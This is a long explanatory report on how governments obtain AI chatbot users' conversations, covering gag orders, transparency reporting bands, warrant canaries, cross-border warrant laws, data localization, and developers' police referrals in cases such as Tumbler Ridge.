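A company that challenges a gag order may also have to hand over the data before a court rules on the challenge. In January 2023, a federal prosecutor served Twitter with a warrant for Donald Trump's account, along with a gag order. Twitter wanted the court to rule on the gag order first and missed the deadline for producing the data by three days. The court fined it $350,000, and an appeals court upheld the fine. OpenAI's promise to notify users before disclosure is therefore hard to keep once a judge has issued a gag order, even if OpenAI thinks the order is unlawful.

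The delayed notice that OpenAI promises can take years to arrive. According to The Intercept's *First Look Media Publishes Warrant Canary, Releases AutoCanary* (2015), Google began a four-year legal fight in 2011 over a gag order that stopped it from telling members of WikiLeaks that the government had asked for their emails.

The FBI can attach a gag to a national security letter without a judge's approval. But if the company objects, the government has 30 days to ask a court to keep the gag in place. The court must do so if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of several harms. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the statute, these include danger to national security or to someone's safety, and interference with an investigation or with diplomatic relations. The government can easily meet this standard, but an official must put a reason in writing.

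Automattic's policy is to demand this review for every letter it receives. In 2017, it described how it had got the gags lifted on five old letters, and it now offers other companies a form for doing the same. A promise to use this procedure would burden OpenAI or Anthropic very little, but there isn't one in their published reports or in OpenAI's policy on government requests. Pfefferkorn asked in 2025 whether OpenAI had ever fought to lift a gag, and OpenAI still hasn't answered in its reports.

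### Reporting bands

A company under a national security gag can't publish the exact number of secret demands it has received, but US law lets it publish a range, called a reporting band. The statute, reproduced by FindLaw, offers several reporting formats, and companies have to choose between more detail and faster publication.

| What the company reports | Width of the band | Delay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
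| Letters, FISA content orders and FISA non-content orders separately, twice a year | 1,000 or 500 | 180 days for FISA orders; 540 days for the first one on a new product | Apple (500) |
| One combined total, twice a year | 250 | None | OpenAI |
| One combined total, once a year | 100 | One year | Anthropic |

The 540-day rule makes it harder for outsiders to monitor government demands for data from new AI products. If a company that reports the way Apple does received its first FISA order for a new chatbot on January 1, 2026, it couldn't include the order in its figures until late June 2027.

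OpenAI reported 0–249 demands affecting 0–249 accounts for the first half of 2024, and the same ranges for the second half of 2025. Anthropic reported 0–99 demands targeting 0–99 accounts for 2023, and the same ranges for 2024.

The bands work reasonably well for large numbers but hide nearly everything about small ones. Apple's figure of 75,500 to 75,999 accounts is accurate to within 1 percent. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Tells Twitter It Can’t Reveal Exactly How Many National Security* (2023) points out that with bands of 500, a company that received 20 letters looks the same as one that received 498. Automattic complains that the rules suit the large companies that helped the Justice Department write them.

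If OpenAI's figure is right, secret demands affected at most 249 of its hundreds of millions of accounts in the second half of 2025. That is good evidence that US agencies were not collecting ChatGPT conversations account by account on a large scale.

A transparency report is weaker evidence that no one has searched everyone's conversations. Under the statute, companies count the "customer selectors targeted", meaning identifiers such as email addresses. Yahoo reportedly received an order to search everyone's email for one digital signature. A company might count such an order as one demand with one selector, or decide that the order targeted no particular customer.

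### Can a company report zero?

The statute on reporting bands applies to "a person subject to a nondisclosure requirement". A company that has never received a secret demand isn't subject to such a requirement, so the statute doesn't stop it from reporting zero. Automattic reported 1–249 demands for the second half of 2019, then "None" for every half-year from 2020 to mid-2025. This suggests that a company can report zero for a later period even if it has received secret demands before.

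EFF's *What is a warrant canary?* argues that a company that publishes a range must have received at least one national security demand, because otherwise it wouldn't have to use the government's prescribed ranges. This inference holds for Automattic, which writes "None" whenever it can. It is also somewhat persuasive for Anthropic, which reported zeros for ordinary requests in early 2025 but "0–99" for national security demands in the same report.

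But Anthropic may also have used the range when it didn't have to. If a company reports "zero" one year and "0–99" the next, readers can tell that it has received its first secret demand. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise using the range from the start, whatever the true number is. Anthropic has done so since at least its figures for 2023, the year it opened Claude to the public. "0–99" is therefore only slight evidence that Anthropic received a secret demand in 2024. The report is stronger evidence that it received fewer than 100 and that they targeted fewer than 100 accounts. Even this information is old, because a one-year delay prevents Anthropic from reporting on 2025 until the end of December 2026.

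OpenAI's transparency report for the second half of 2024, as posted on its website, has no national security section. OpenAI may have dropped the section because it received no secret demands in that period, or it may have forgotten to include it.

In 2014, Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the secret demands it had received in the second half of 2013. According to EFF, the FBI refused to let it publish the number of surveillance orders in bands such as 1–99. Twitter sued that October for the right to report more precisely. Just Security reported at the time that Twitter also wanted to tell users which kinds of demand it had not received.

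The difference between "0–99" and "1–99" matters because it shows whether a company has received any demands at all. The government argued that foreign spies could use such details to work out which services it was watching. For example, a spy choosing between two chatbots would benefit from knowing that the developer of one had never received a secret order.

Twitter lost in the district court in 2020, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighboring states, upheld that decision in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023). Judge Daniel Bress wrote that the government can't "fend off every First Amendment challenge by invoking national security" (Fortune, 2023). But the judges had read classified evidence about the harm that publishing the figures could do, and found it persuasive. Twitter's lawyers weren't allowed to see this evidence, so they had to argue against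 reasons they didn't fully know. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, more than nine years after Twitter sued over six months of figures.

The ruling concerned a company that had received demands. It doesn't prevent a company that has received none from saying so.

### Warrant canaries

Some companies have tried to get around gag orders with a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have received no secret demand. If a company receives one, it stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer that a demand may have arrived. In *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, Wexler (2014) describes how this shifts the dispute from whether the government can compel silence to whether it can compel a lie.

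The First Amendment generally protects people from having to express things against their will. In 1977, the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire couldn't make drivers display "Live Free or Die" on their license plates. The government can order a company to keep quiet about a national security letter, but to keep the company's warrant canary in place, it would have to make the company publish a statement that both know is false. In an article on tracking canaries, EFF wrote that it knew of no case in which a court had upheld compelled false speech, and that no court had yet ruled on the theory behind canaries.

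A judge might reject the theory and treat the canary's removal as a disclosure, because the company set up the canary in advance to get around a gag order. The Twitter ruling helps the government. If the FBI can forbid a company to report "1–99" demands because that range reveals that at least one has arrived, it can argue that removing a canary reveals the same thing.

The company could answer that the government stopped Twitter from speaking, whereas here it would be forcing the company to deceive its own users. Wexler concludes that such a challenge could succeed "under certain circumstances". The company would probably have a better chance if its canary were dated and had to be renewed, because renewing it would mean making a new false statement, whereas an undated canary could stay on a website without the company doing anything.

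Other countries may be less tolerant of warrant canaries. An Australian law made it a crime to reveal that certain warrants for journalists' data existed or didn't exist (Schneier, 2015, *Australia Outlaws Warrant Canaries*).

Apple published one of the first prominent canaries in November 2013, when it said it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the FBI's power to demand business records. Its next reports left that sentence out, which journalists noticed in September 2014. Apple might have received such an order, or it might have dropped the sentence when it changed the reports' format after the Justice Department introduced new rules in January 2014 on reporting secret demands in ranges.

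Reddit's case was clearer. Its report published in early 2015 said it had never received a national security letter or a FISA order. The next report, on March 31, 2016, omitted this statement (Schneier, 2016, *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*). Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said he had been advised not to comment either way. Users could reasonably infer that Reddit had received something, but not what it was, whose account it concerned or whether Reddit had objected.

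A canary is also useless if nobody notices it's gone. In 2015, EFF and several partners therefore launched Canary Watch, a website that tracked dozens of canaries. They closed it the following year. Companies worded their canaries differently, published them late and changed their formats, so it was often impossible to tell whether a canary had disappeared because of a secret order or a forgotten page update.

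### How much a missing canary reveals

False alarms make a missing canary much weaker evidence of a secret order, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer with a canary has a 10 percent chance of receiving a secret order in a given year. If it receives one, it has an 80 percent chance of removing the canary. If it doesn't, the canary still has a 10 percent chance of disappearing for some other reason, such as a new website. If the canary disappears that year, the chance that the developer has received an order is therefore only about 47 percent.

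Out of 1,000 such developers, 100 would receive an order, and 80 of those would remove their canaries. Of the 900 that received no order, 90 would remove theirs anyway. A reader who saw that a canary had disappeared would be looking at one of 170 cases, of which 80 involved an order. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

P(order | removed) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 47%

The canary's disappearance raises the probability of an order from 10 percent to 47 percent, so it's still slightly more likely that there was no order. A canary that stays up is more reassuring, because only 20 of the 830 developers that kept theirs (about 2.4 percent) received an order.

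If developers were more careful and only 1 percent of canaries disappeared by accident, there would be a 90 percent chance that a missing canary meant an order. A developer can therefore make its canary much more informative by publishing it on fixed dates in fixed words. First Look Media, which published The Intercept at the time, released a free program called AutoCanary that can help by producing digitally signed statements.

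No leading AI developer appears to publish a warrant canary. The transparency pages of OpenAI and Anthropic don't contain one. Either company could start one only if it had never received a secret demand, or had received none during the period the statement covered. A general canary also wouldn't suit a service with hundreds of millions of users, because the first national security letter would probably arrive early. After that, the company could no longer say it had never received one, even if the letter covered only one person's name and address.

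A narrower canary might last longer and reveal more. In *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you*, technicallyprivate is skeptical of the whole idea but describes six canaries that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has kept on its website since 2019. In one, Cloudflare states that it has never turned over its encryption keys. The company can receive any number of ordinary demands without having to remove that statement.

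An AI developer could similarly state every three months that it had never searched all its users' conversations for a government. If the reports about Yahoo's email scanning are right, Yahoo could not truthfully have renewed such a statement after 2015. But a canary is reliable only if the person who signs it knows what the company is doing, and even Yahoo's security team reportedly did not know about the scanning.

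## Data localization and the laws of several countries

Most people who use American chatbots live outside the United States, and many governments and businesses want their data kept in or near their own countries. Data localization laws require data to be stored or processed inside a particular country. Data residency is a commercial option that lets a customer have its data stored in a chosen region. Both affect where a conversation is stored, but buyers often assume that they also determine which governments can read it.

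Suppose Lena's employer in Munich buys a chatbot from a developer in San Francisco and chooses to have its data stored in Frankfurt. Lena, the engineer with the Iranian customer, asks the chatbot the same question about selling machine parts.

| Question | Answer for Lena's conversation |
|---|---|
| Where does it sit? | On a server in Frankfurt |
| Who controls it? | Her employer decides what the data is for, but the developer's engineers in San Francisco can retrieve it |
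| Which company can a government order to produce it? | The American developer, its European subsidiary, the owner of the data center or Lena's employer, depending on which government is asking |
| Whose law protects Lena? | Mainly EU and German law; US law protects her less than it protects Americans |

By itself, choosing Frankfurt changes only the first answer.

### How an American warrant reaches Frankfurt

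Microsoft and the US government fought for more than four years over whether a US warrant covers emails stored abroad. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a customer's emails, and Microsoft refused to hand over those it stored in Dublin. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. The government then asked the Supreme Court, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Wall, Blanco and colleagues), whether a provider must disclose emails under its control "even if the provider has decided to store that material abroad".

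Congress answered the question in March 2018, before the Supreme Court did, by passing the CLOUD Act. The Act added a section to the Stored Communications Act, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, which requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is stored. Investigators still need the same legal process as before. The Act requires the company to retrieve the data and doesn't let investigators search a German server themselves.

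A developer whose engineers can retrieve a user's conversation would struggle to deny controlling it. Putting the server in a subsidiary's name helps only if the subsidiary can refuse its parent's instructions. A European company that does enough business in the United States may also fall under the jurisdiction of American courts.

Lena also has weaker protection than an American user. Where the Stored Communications Act doesn't require a warrant, Americans can still rely on the Fourth Amendment. But the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the amendment didn't cover a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico, so Lena may not be able to rely on it. Prosecutors usually get a warrant for content anyway. If they didn't, a promise like OpenAI's to insist on "a valid warrant or equivalent" would protect Lena more than it would protect an American.

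The CLOUD Act gives providers 14 days to object when a demand conflicts with foreign law. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer isn't American and doesn't live in the United States, and that disclosure risks breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The judge then weighs both countries' interests, the penalties the provider faces abroad, and whether investigators could get the evidence another way.

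However, only governments that have a special agreement with the United States qualify. Britain's took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024, but Germany has none. Lena's developer would have to rely on comity, an older principle that courts should consider other countries' laws. Comity offers only modest hope, because the Supreme Court held in 1987 that a French law against disclosing evidence didn't stop an American court from ordering disclosure.

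### What Microsoft could not guarantee

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's approval. PPC Land quotes his reply: "No, I cannot guarantee it." Carniaux added that Microsoft resists unfounded requests and that none had affected a European company in recent years. His colleague Pierre Lagarde testified that European customers' data had not left the EU since January 2025, under a contractual guarantee. Both answers can be true because data can stay in Europe until a valid American order requires Microsoft to send it.

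Members of the National Assembly raised the question again in May 2026, at a hearing that also included Google and Amazon. According to the minutes, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), they repeatedly asked Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, whether the company would have to hand over data once it had lost its appeals. She never answered yes or no, but said that Microsoft challenges such requests in court, had never disclosed a European public administration's data, and had seen one case involving a private company in three years. Either that case came after Carniaux's testimony or the two witnesses were counting different things.

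Google Cloud's Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes said more bluntly that Google cooperates when a German, American or French judge asks it to. He said Google receives nearly 15,000 French requests a year and answers 80 percent of them. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, since Microsoft's concerned business customers. Still, they suggest that a French user's data is much more likely to go to the French police than to the FBI.

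### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies may respond to foreign authorities' requests for personal data. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article allows for other grounds, so European regulators require a company to have one legal basis for disclosing the data and another for sending it outside the EU. Unlawful transfers can bring fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

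Under a treaty, the FBI's request would go through the US Justice Department to the German authorities, who would apply German law. That would satisfy Article 48, but the process often takes months. The FBI has little reason to wait if it can serve a warrant in San Francisco.

The GDPR also governs routine transfers of personal data abroad. Since 2023, companies have been able to send this data to American firms that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of US intelligence powers. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the May 2026 hearing, challenged the 2023 framework, lost in a lower EU court in September 2025, and appealed. Once a copy of Lena's conversation has lawfully reached San Francisco under the framework, Article 48 probably protects her less. That is a valid but limited reason to keep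 the data in Frankfurt.

If an American judge upholds the warrant and no European exception fits, the developer must break one of the two laws. It will probably break the European one, because an American court can punish a refusal within days, while a European regulator would first have to learn of the disclosure, which a gag order might prevent. De Bilbao told the French parliamentarians that Microsoft's contracts commit it to respect EU law in all cases. Microsoft can't be sure of keeping that promise while it also has to obey American courts.

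### Orders from European police

European governments have given themselves a similar power. Since August 18, 2026, a judge or prosecutor in one EU country has been able to order a provider in another to produce evidence without asking the second country's authorities to collect it. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) notes that the storage location "is not decisive", just as under the CLOUD Act, and that uncooperative companies risk penalties of up to 2 percent of worldwide turnover. *The EU’s E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) explains that companies serving the EU must also name an establishment or representative there to receive the orders.

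A provider has 10 days to produce data after receiving an EU production order, or 8 hours in an emergency, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. An authority can also order it to preserve data for 60 days, plus another 30, so a provider may have to keep conversations it promised to delete after 30 days. Both kinds of order reach only data the provider has already stored, so police can't use them to follow a conversation live. The regulation doesn't cover Denmark.

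If the developer's European office is in Dublin, a German court investigating Lena's exports could send its order there. If the order seeks the content of her conversations, the suspected offense generally has to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The court, rather than the developer, must inform Lena, and it can delay doing so. A developer that promises to notify users before disclosure may therefore have to stay silent.

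The developer could object that the rules don't apply to it, because they cover services that store data for users only if storage is "a defining component" of the service. It could say that its product answers questions and that storage is incidental, though this is awkward for a company that advertises saved chats, files and memory. It could also cite the Stored Communications Act, which generally forbids American providers to give content to foreign governments. Under the EU rules, a European court can review such conflicts but can still require disclosure. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found that many countries, including the Netherlands, still had significant gaps in implementation when the rules took effect.

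Agreements under the CLOUD Act are meant to remove this kind of conflict. British police investigating serious crime can send orders directly to American providers, and US law allows the providers to disclose content in response. The orders may not target Americans or anyone in the United States. The US Justice Department told Congress in 2024 that Britain had sent more than 20,000 such orders in about two years, nearly all for wiretaps, while American agencies had sent 63 to British providers. The EU began negotiating its own agreement in 2019 but still had none in late 2025.

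### China, Russia and India

Governments often defend data localization as protection against foreign spies, but it also makes it easier for their own police to get data. An Indian officer who wants emails from an American company may have to make a treaty request and get an American judge's approval. If the company keeps the emails on a server in Mumbai and employs people there, the officer can seize the server or threaten the staff with prosecution, even if American law still forbids disclosure.

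China requires operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle very large amounts of personal data to store the data they collect in China inside the country. The French senator Richard (2025) points out in *proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* that China's intelligence law obliges citizens and companies to support the intelligence services at home and abroad. A 2021 Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Together, these laws restrict other governments' access to the data while securing the Chinese government's own.

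Since 2015, Russia has required companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data in databases in the country, and it blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not complying. A separate law requires messaging services to store the content of messages for up to six months and help the security services decrypt them. A service covered by that law can't promise to erase a deleted message after 30 days. After Telegram refused to hand over its encryption keys, Russia tried for two years to block it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2024 that the storage and decryption rules violated the right to privacy, but Russia had already left the European Convention on Human Rights.

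India's localization rules are less strict. Payment companies must keep payment data in the country, but most other personal data can leave unless the government restricts it. Rules published in November 2025 let the government require the largest data holders to keep specified data in India. According to Richard's report, India's data protection law also requires companies to give the government data it needs for purposes such as security and public order. Under an older law, people who refuse to help officials decrypt data can face up to seven years in prison.

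As of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't offer their services in China or Russia, so those governments had few local staff or servers to target. The companies can't protect Indian users by staying out of India without giving up one of the largest markets for chatbots.

### Apple's Chinese iCloud

Apple chose to stay in China, and in February 2018 it moved the iCloud accounts of mainland Chinese users, including their photos, documents and backups, to a service run by GCBD, a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. GCBD still runs the service. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) cites Apple's privacy statement as confirmation that the data is stored in China.

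Apple also moved the encryption keys to China. While the keys were in the United States, Chinese police who wanted a readable copy of a backup had to deal with Apple under American law, which forbids giving content to a foreign government without an agreement. After the move, they could ask GCBD, a Chinese company with no such restriction. Apple said that it, not GCBD, controlled the keys, but the Chinese government could order Apple's staff and GCBD to cooperate, and might seize the equipment if they didn't.

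In 2021, the New York Times compared Apple's figures from before and after China's cybersecurity law took effect. In the three years before, Apple challenged 42 Chinese requests for iCloud content and provided no content. In the three years after, it provided content in nine cases and challenged three requests. These numbers are small, and they include only requests that reached Apple, so they don't show what Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), the Chinese company that operates iCloud in mainland China, did. Apple told the newspaper that it had never compromised the security of its users' data in China.

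All four answers in Lena's table changed for these users: the data moved to China, a state-owned company became its operator, Chinese police could ask a local company for data, and American law lost most of its force. An AI developer offering a chatbot in China would probably have to accept similar changes. It might have to give up more, because a chatbot has to read a prompt to answer it, while a storage service can store files it can't read.

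### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, does not need a local partner. According to its privacy policy, it stores the personal data it collects, including prompts, in China. A German who uses DeepSeek's app therefore sends conversations to a company that Chinese authorities can directly compel to hand them over.

European law formally protects that user, but regulators have found it hard to enforce. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, after the company replied that European law didn't apply to it. In June 2025 Berlin's commissioner concluded that DeepSeek hadn't shown that data in China was protected to European standards, and reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful.

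Much less is known about what the Chinese government has actually obtained. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had shared user information with Beijing, but published no evidence. China's foreign ministry has denied that the government asks companies to collect or store data illegally. Even if the official is wrong, DeepSeek could hardly refuse a government demand for the chats, and it would be unlikely to disclose one.

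These risks apply more to DeepSeek's own service than to its models. The company publishes many of its models for anyone to download, so a hospital in Hamburg could run one on its own computers without sending prompts to China. If a startup in Texas offered the same model as an app, its users' chats would be subject to American warrants. Whether a chatbot is "Chinese" therefore depends on who runs the servers as well as who trained the model.

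### Britain's order to Apple

Britain sought access to encrypted data without requiring companies to move it. Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting, keeps the keys for most data on users' devices, so Apple can't read their backups even if a court orders it to. In early 2025, the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help investigators. The Washington Post revealed the order in February, and Apple soon stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain.

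Britain's first notice to Apple reportedly covered users worldwide. After American protests, Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop it. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued another notice in September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new demand as limited to British users. Apple's first legal challenge ended because circumstances had changed, and the company brought a second in July 2026.

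The government refused throughout to confirm that any notice existed. It argued that confirming this would damage national security, and that its inquiries had identified no official who leaked the story. In a judgment of November 19, 2026, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), sitting as the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. They inferred that officials had authorized the briefings to newspapers, so confirmation would tell an adversary little. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) praises the judges for testing the government's claims in a way "rooted in how government and the press operate in the real world".

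The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the law cannot be used to regulate the security features a company offers and that the notice interferes too much with privacy. A government spokesperson replied that Apple has helped catch criminals for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). British users who had already switched the setting on will have to switch it off, but as of late November Apple had set no deadline.

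Apple says it has never built a backdoor and never will. Withdrawing the setting allowed it to keep that promise and let users see that something had changed, though it couldn't tell them why. Even its contacts with the US government needed British permission. Two members of Congress told the tribunal that Apple could brief the vice president and the attorney general, but not Congress.

Chatbot developers that can read their users' conversations have no comparable protection to withdraw, but the case matters to them because a government might order them not to adopt one.

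### What residency offers bind

OpenAI introduced data residency in Europe in February 2025, and later added India, Japan and other countries. It offered the option to business, education and API customers, but not to people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI mainly commits to storing content such as prompts, responses and uploaded files in the chosen region. Some of the processing can happen elsewhere, so customers have to check that separately. For API customers in Europe, OpenAI combined regional processing with zero data retention, and the zero retention probably limits government access more than the region does.

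Customers can also use AI models through a cloud company, such as Claude through Amazon, and choose a region. Cloud companies sell several kinds of separation from the United States, which differ mainly in who runs the system.

| Arrangement | What it binds | Who could face an American order |
|---|---|---|
| Regional storage from an American developer, such as OpenAI | Where the developer stores content | The developer |
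| A European region of an American cloud, such as Microsoft's EU Data Boundary | Where the cloud company stores and processes data | The cloud company |
| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, opened in January 2026 | Location, plus day-to-day operation by European staff | Amazon, which still owns it |
| A European operator using American technology, such as S3NS (Thales, with Google's software) or Bleu (Orange and Capgemini, with Microsoft's) | Location, operation and ownership | The operator, if an American court has jurisdiction over it |

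Amazon told the French parliamentarians that nobody outside Europe has operational control of its sovereign cloud. That would strengthen the argument that the American parent can't retrieve the data, which seems untested in court. S3NS and Bleu go further in limiting American control. Thales controls S3NS, and Google has only a non-voting observer's seat, so a government that orders Google to hand over a customer's files shouldn't get them.

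France's security agency awards the SecNumCloud label to cloud services that meet strict standards, including protection from foreign laws. S3NS earned it in December 2025. Richard reports that certified services cost 25 to 40 percent more than uncertified ones from the same provider. That may be worth paying to protect a ministry's secrets, but few people would pay it for ordinary chatbot use, such as asking about a tax letter.

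For many Europeans, the simplest alternative is a European developer such as Mistral, in Paris. Using Mistral would make it easier for French investigators to find a company to serve with a legal demand for the data, and harder for American investigators, at least if Mistral kept the data off American clouds.

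## Reports that developers make to the police

Promises about legal process apply when a government asks a developer for a conversation. They don't cover police referrals, in which the developer's own staff read a conversation, decide that somebody may be in danger and contact the authorities without being asked.

### From an automated flag to a referral

Developers use automated filters to find conversations that may break their usage policies, and send the most serious ones to human reviewers. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's process in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. Reviewers decide whether the user broke the rules, which can lead to a ban, and whether to refer the account to the police.

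The filter screens chats first because reviewers couldn't read those of hundreds of millions of people. Reviewers then judge whether a flagged chat is a real threat. The same violent sentence could come from a novelist, a teenager showing off or someone with a gun, and the filter can't reliably distinguish them. Reviewers usually have only the conversation to go on, so a developer that couldn't read its users' chats would usually have no basis for a judgment.

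### The emergency exception

If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it bans providers from volunteering the contents of chats but makes an exception for emergencies. A provider may disclose content if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. A similar exception covers account records.

No judge reviews the decision, and the provider doesn't have to tell the user. The Act generally protects a provider that acted in good faith, even if there turns out to have been no danger. The Justice Department must tell Congress each year the number of accounts whose contents it received this way, but that count leaves out disclosures to state and local police.

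Police can also use the exception to ask for data, which creates a risk of fraud. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given user data to hackers who sent forged emergency requests. A developer that contacts the police on its own initiative avoids this problem because it chooses whom to call.

The Fourth Amendment doesn't require a judge to approve these reports, because it doesn't apply when a company searches its own systems on its own initiative. The police may generally look at whatever the company's employees have already seen, but not much more. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that investigators needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had flagged but that no Google employee had opened. Human review protects users from the filter's mistakes, but it therefore also makes it easier for the police to read the flagged conversation without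 a warrant. They would normally still need one for the rest of the account.

The emergency exception, read literally, covers disclosure only to American authorities, because the Act defines a "governmental entity" as a US federal, state or local agency. If a user in Canada threatens someone, OpenAI can send account details directly to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). To share the conversation, it might have to go through an American agency such as the FBI, or argue that the user consented by accepting its terms.

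### Why child abuse reports are different

Federal law requires American providers to report an apparent offense involving child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know of it. A very large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that.

Reporting a threat also requires a different kind of judgment, because a reviewer who reads a violent message has to guess what the writer will do, while an abuse image is itself evidence of a crime. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how readily OpenAI reports threats from the large number of child abuse reports it makes.

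The law that requires companies to report child abuse material doesn't require them to search for it. If it did, courts could treat the companies as agents of the government, and defendants could argue that each search needed a warrant. Lawmakers who want developers to look for violent users face the same difficulty.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The user's posts included scenarios of gun violence, according to CKOM, a Canadian radio station citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it but did not tell the police. O'Leary says this was because OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

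On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting, gives this account.

After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who come back, but the company found this account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. If a developer bans a dangerous person without referring them to the police, that person can return on a new account without the police having been warned.

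British Columbia disputes OpenAI's account of the decision. Its lawsuit alleges that safety team members recommended contacting the police, and that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any disagreement among staff. If the allegation is true, the referral process worked until leaders made the final decision, and a looser written standard for referrals might not have changed the outcome.

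### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter, dated 16 days after the shooting, describes a looser test for referring users to police, but doesn't quote the full text of either version. The old test required "credible and imminent planning". Under the new test, OpenAI may refer a user who never mentions "the target, means, and timing" of an attack, if there may still be a "potential risk of imminent violence". Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

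OpenAI seems to have begun this work before the shooting, because O'Leary says it consulted experts on the criteria "several months ago". O'Leary doesn't say in the letter whether OpenAI applied the looser test to accounts it had already banned. If it had done so in, say, December 2025, it might have referred this account to the police in time.

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI wrote in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that it might refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It added that it wasn't referring self-harm cases at the time. O'Leary explained the looser test in a letter to a minister, but the letter doesn't mention any notice to users. Someone who had read the August post therefore couldn't have known that OpenAI now needed less evidence to make a referral.

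OpenAI had met with several Canadian ministers two days before the letter. It promised them a direct contact for Canadian police, further work on its referral criteria and regular reviews of the thresholds its automated filters use. The ministers obtained these commitments without making a legal demand.

### The Florida arrest

In late September 2026, sheriff's deputies in Florida arrested a 30-year-old woman over messages she had allegedly written to Claude. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) describes two of them. Early on September 26, she allegedly wrote that she was about to shoot up the sheriff's office, and about 20 hours later that she had bought a new gun that day.

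Nearly everything known about Anthropic's role comes from the arrest report. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), investigators wrote that Anthropic's system monitors for key phrases and threatening content, that it passed the messages to human reviewers because of their severity, and that the reviewers alerted law enforcement. Anthropic hadn't commented publicly on the case as of October 5. Its published policies allow such a report, but they don't show whether it made this one, which messages it sent, or what else its reviewers considered.

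Prosecutors charged the woman under a Florida law on written threats, which carries a sentence of up to 15 years. The sheriff told a local television station that she used Claude like a "diary". If true, that could matter to her defense, because the law covers threats sent in a way that another person may view, and someone writing a diary doesn't expect a reader. A prosecutor could reply that Anthropic's terms warn users that its staff may read flagged chats. On that argument, the safety review that brought the message to the sheriff's attention would also help make it a crime. The Supreme Court's decision in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) also requires prosecutors to show that the defendant at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would see the message as a threat.

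The arrest doesn't prove that the suspect was guilty or that the referral prevented a shooting. But even a cautious reviewer would probably call the police if a user wrote about attacking a named target and then, within a day, about a new gun.

### Lawsuits over silence

British Columbia filed its lawsuit in a federal court in San Francisco on September 21, 2026. It wants damages, including the cost of a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* calls the province the latest to sue OpenAI over the attack.

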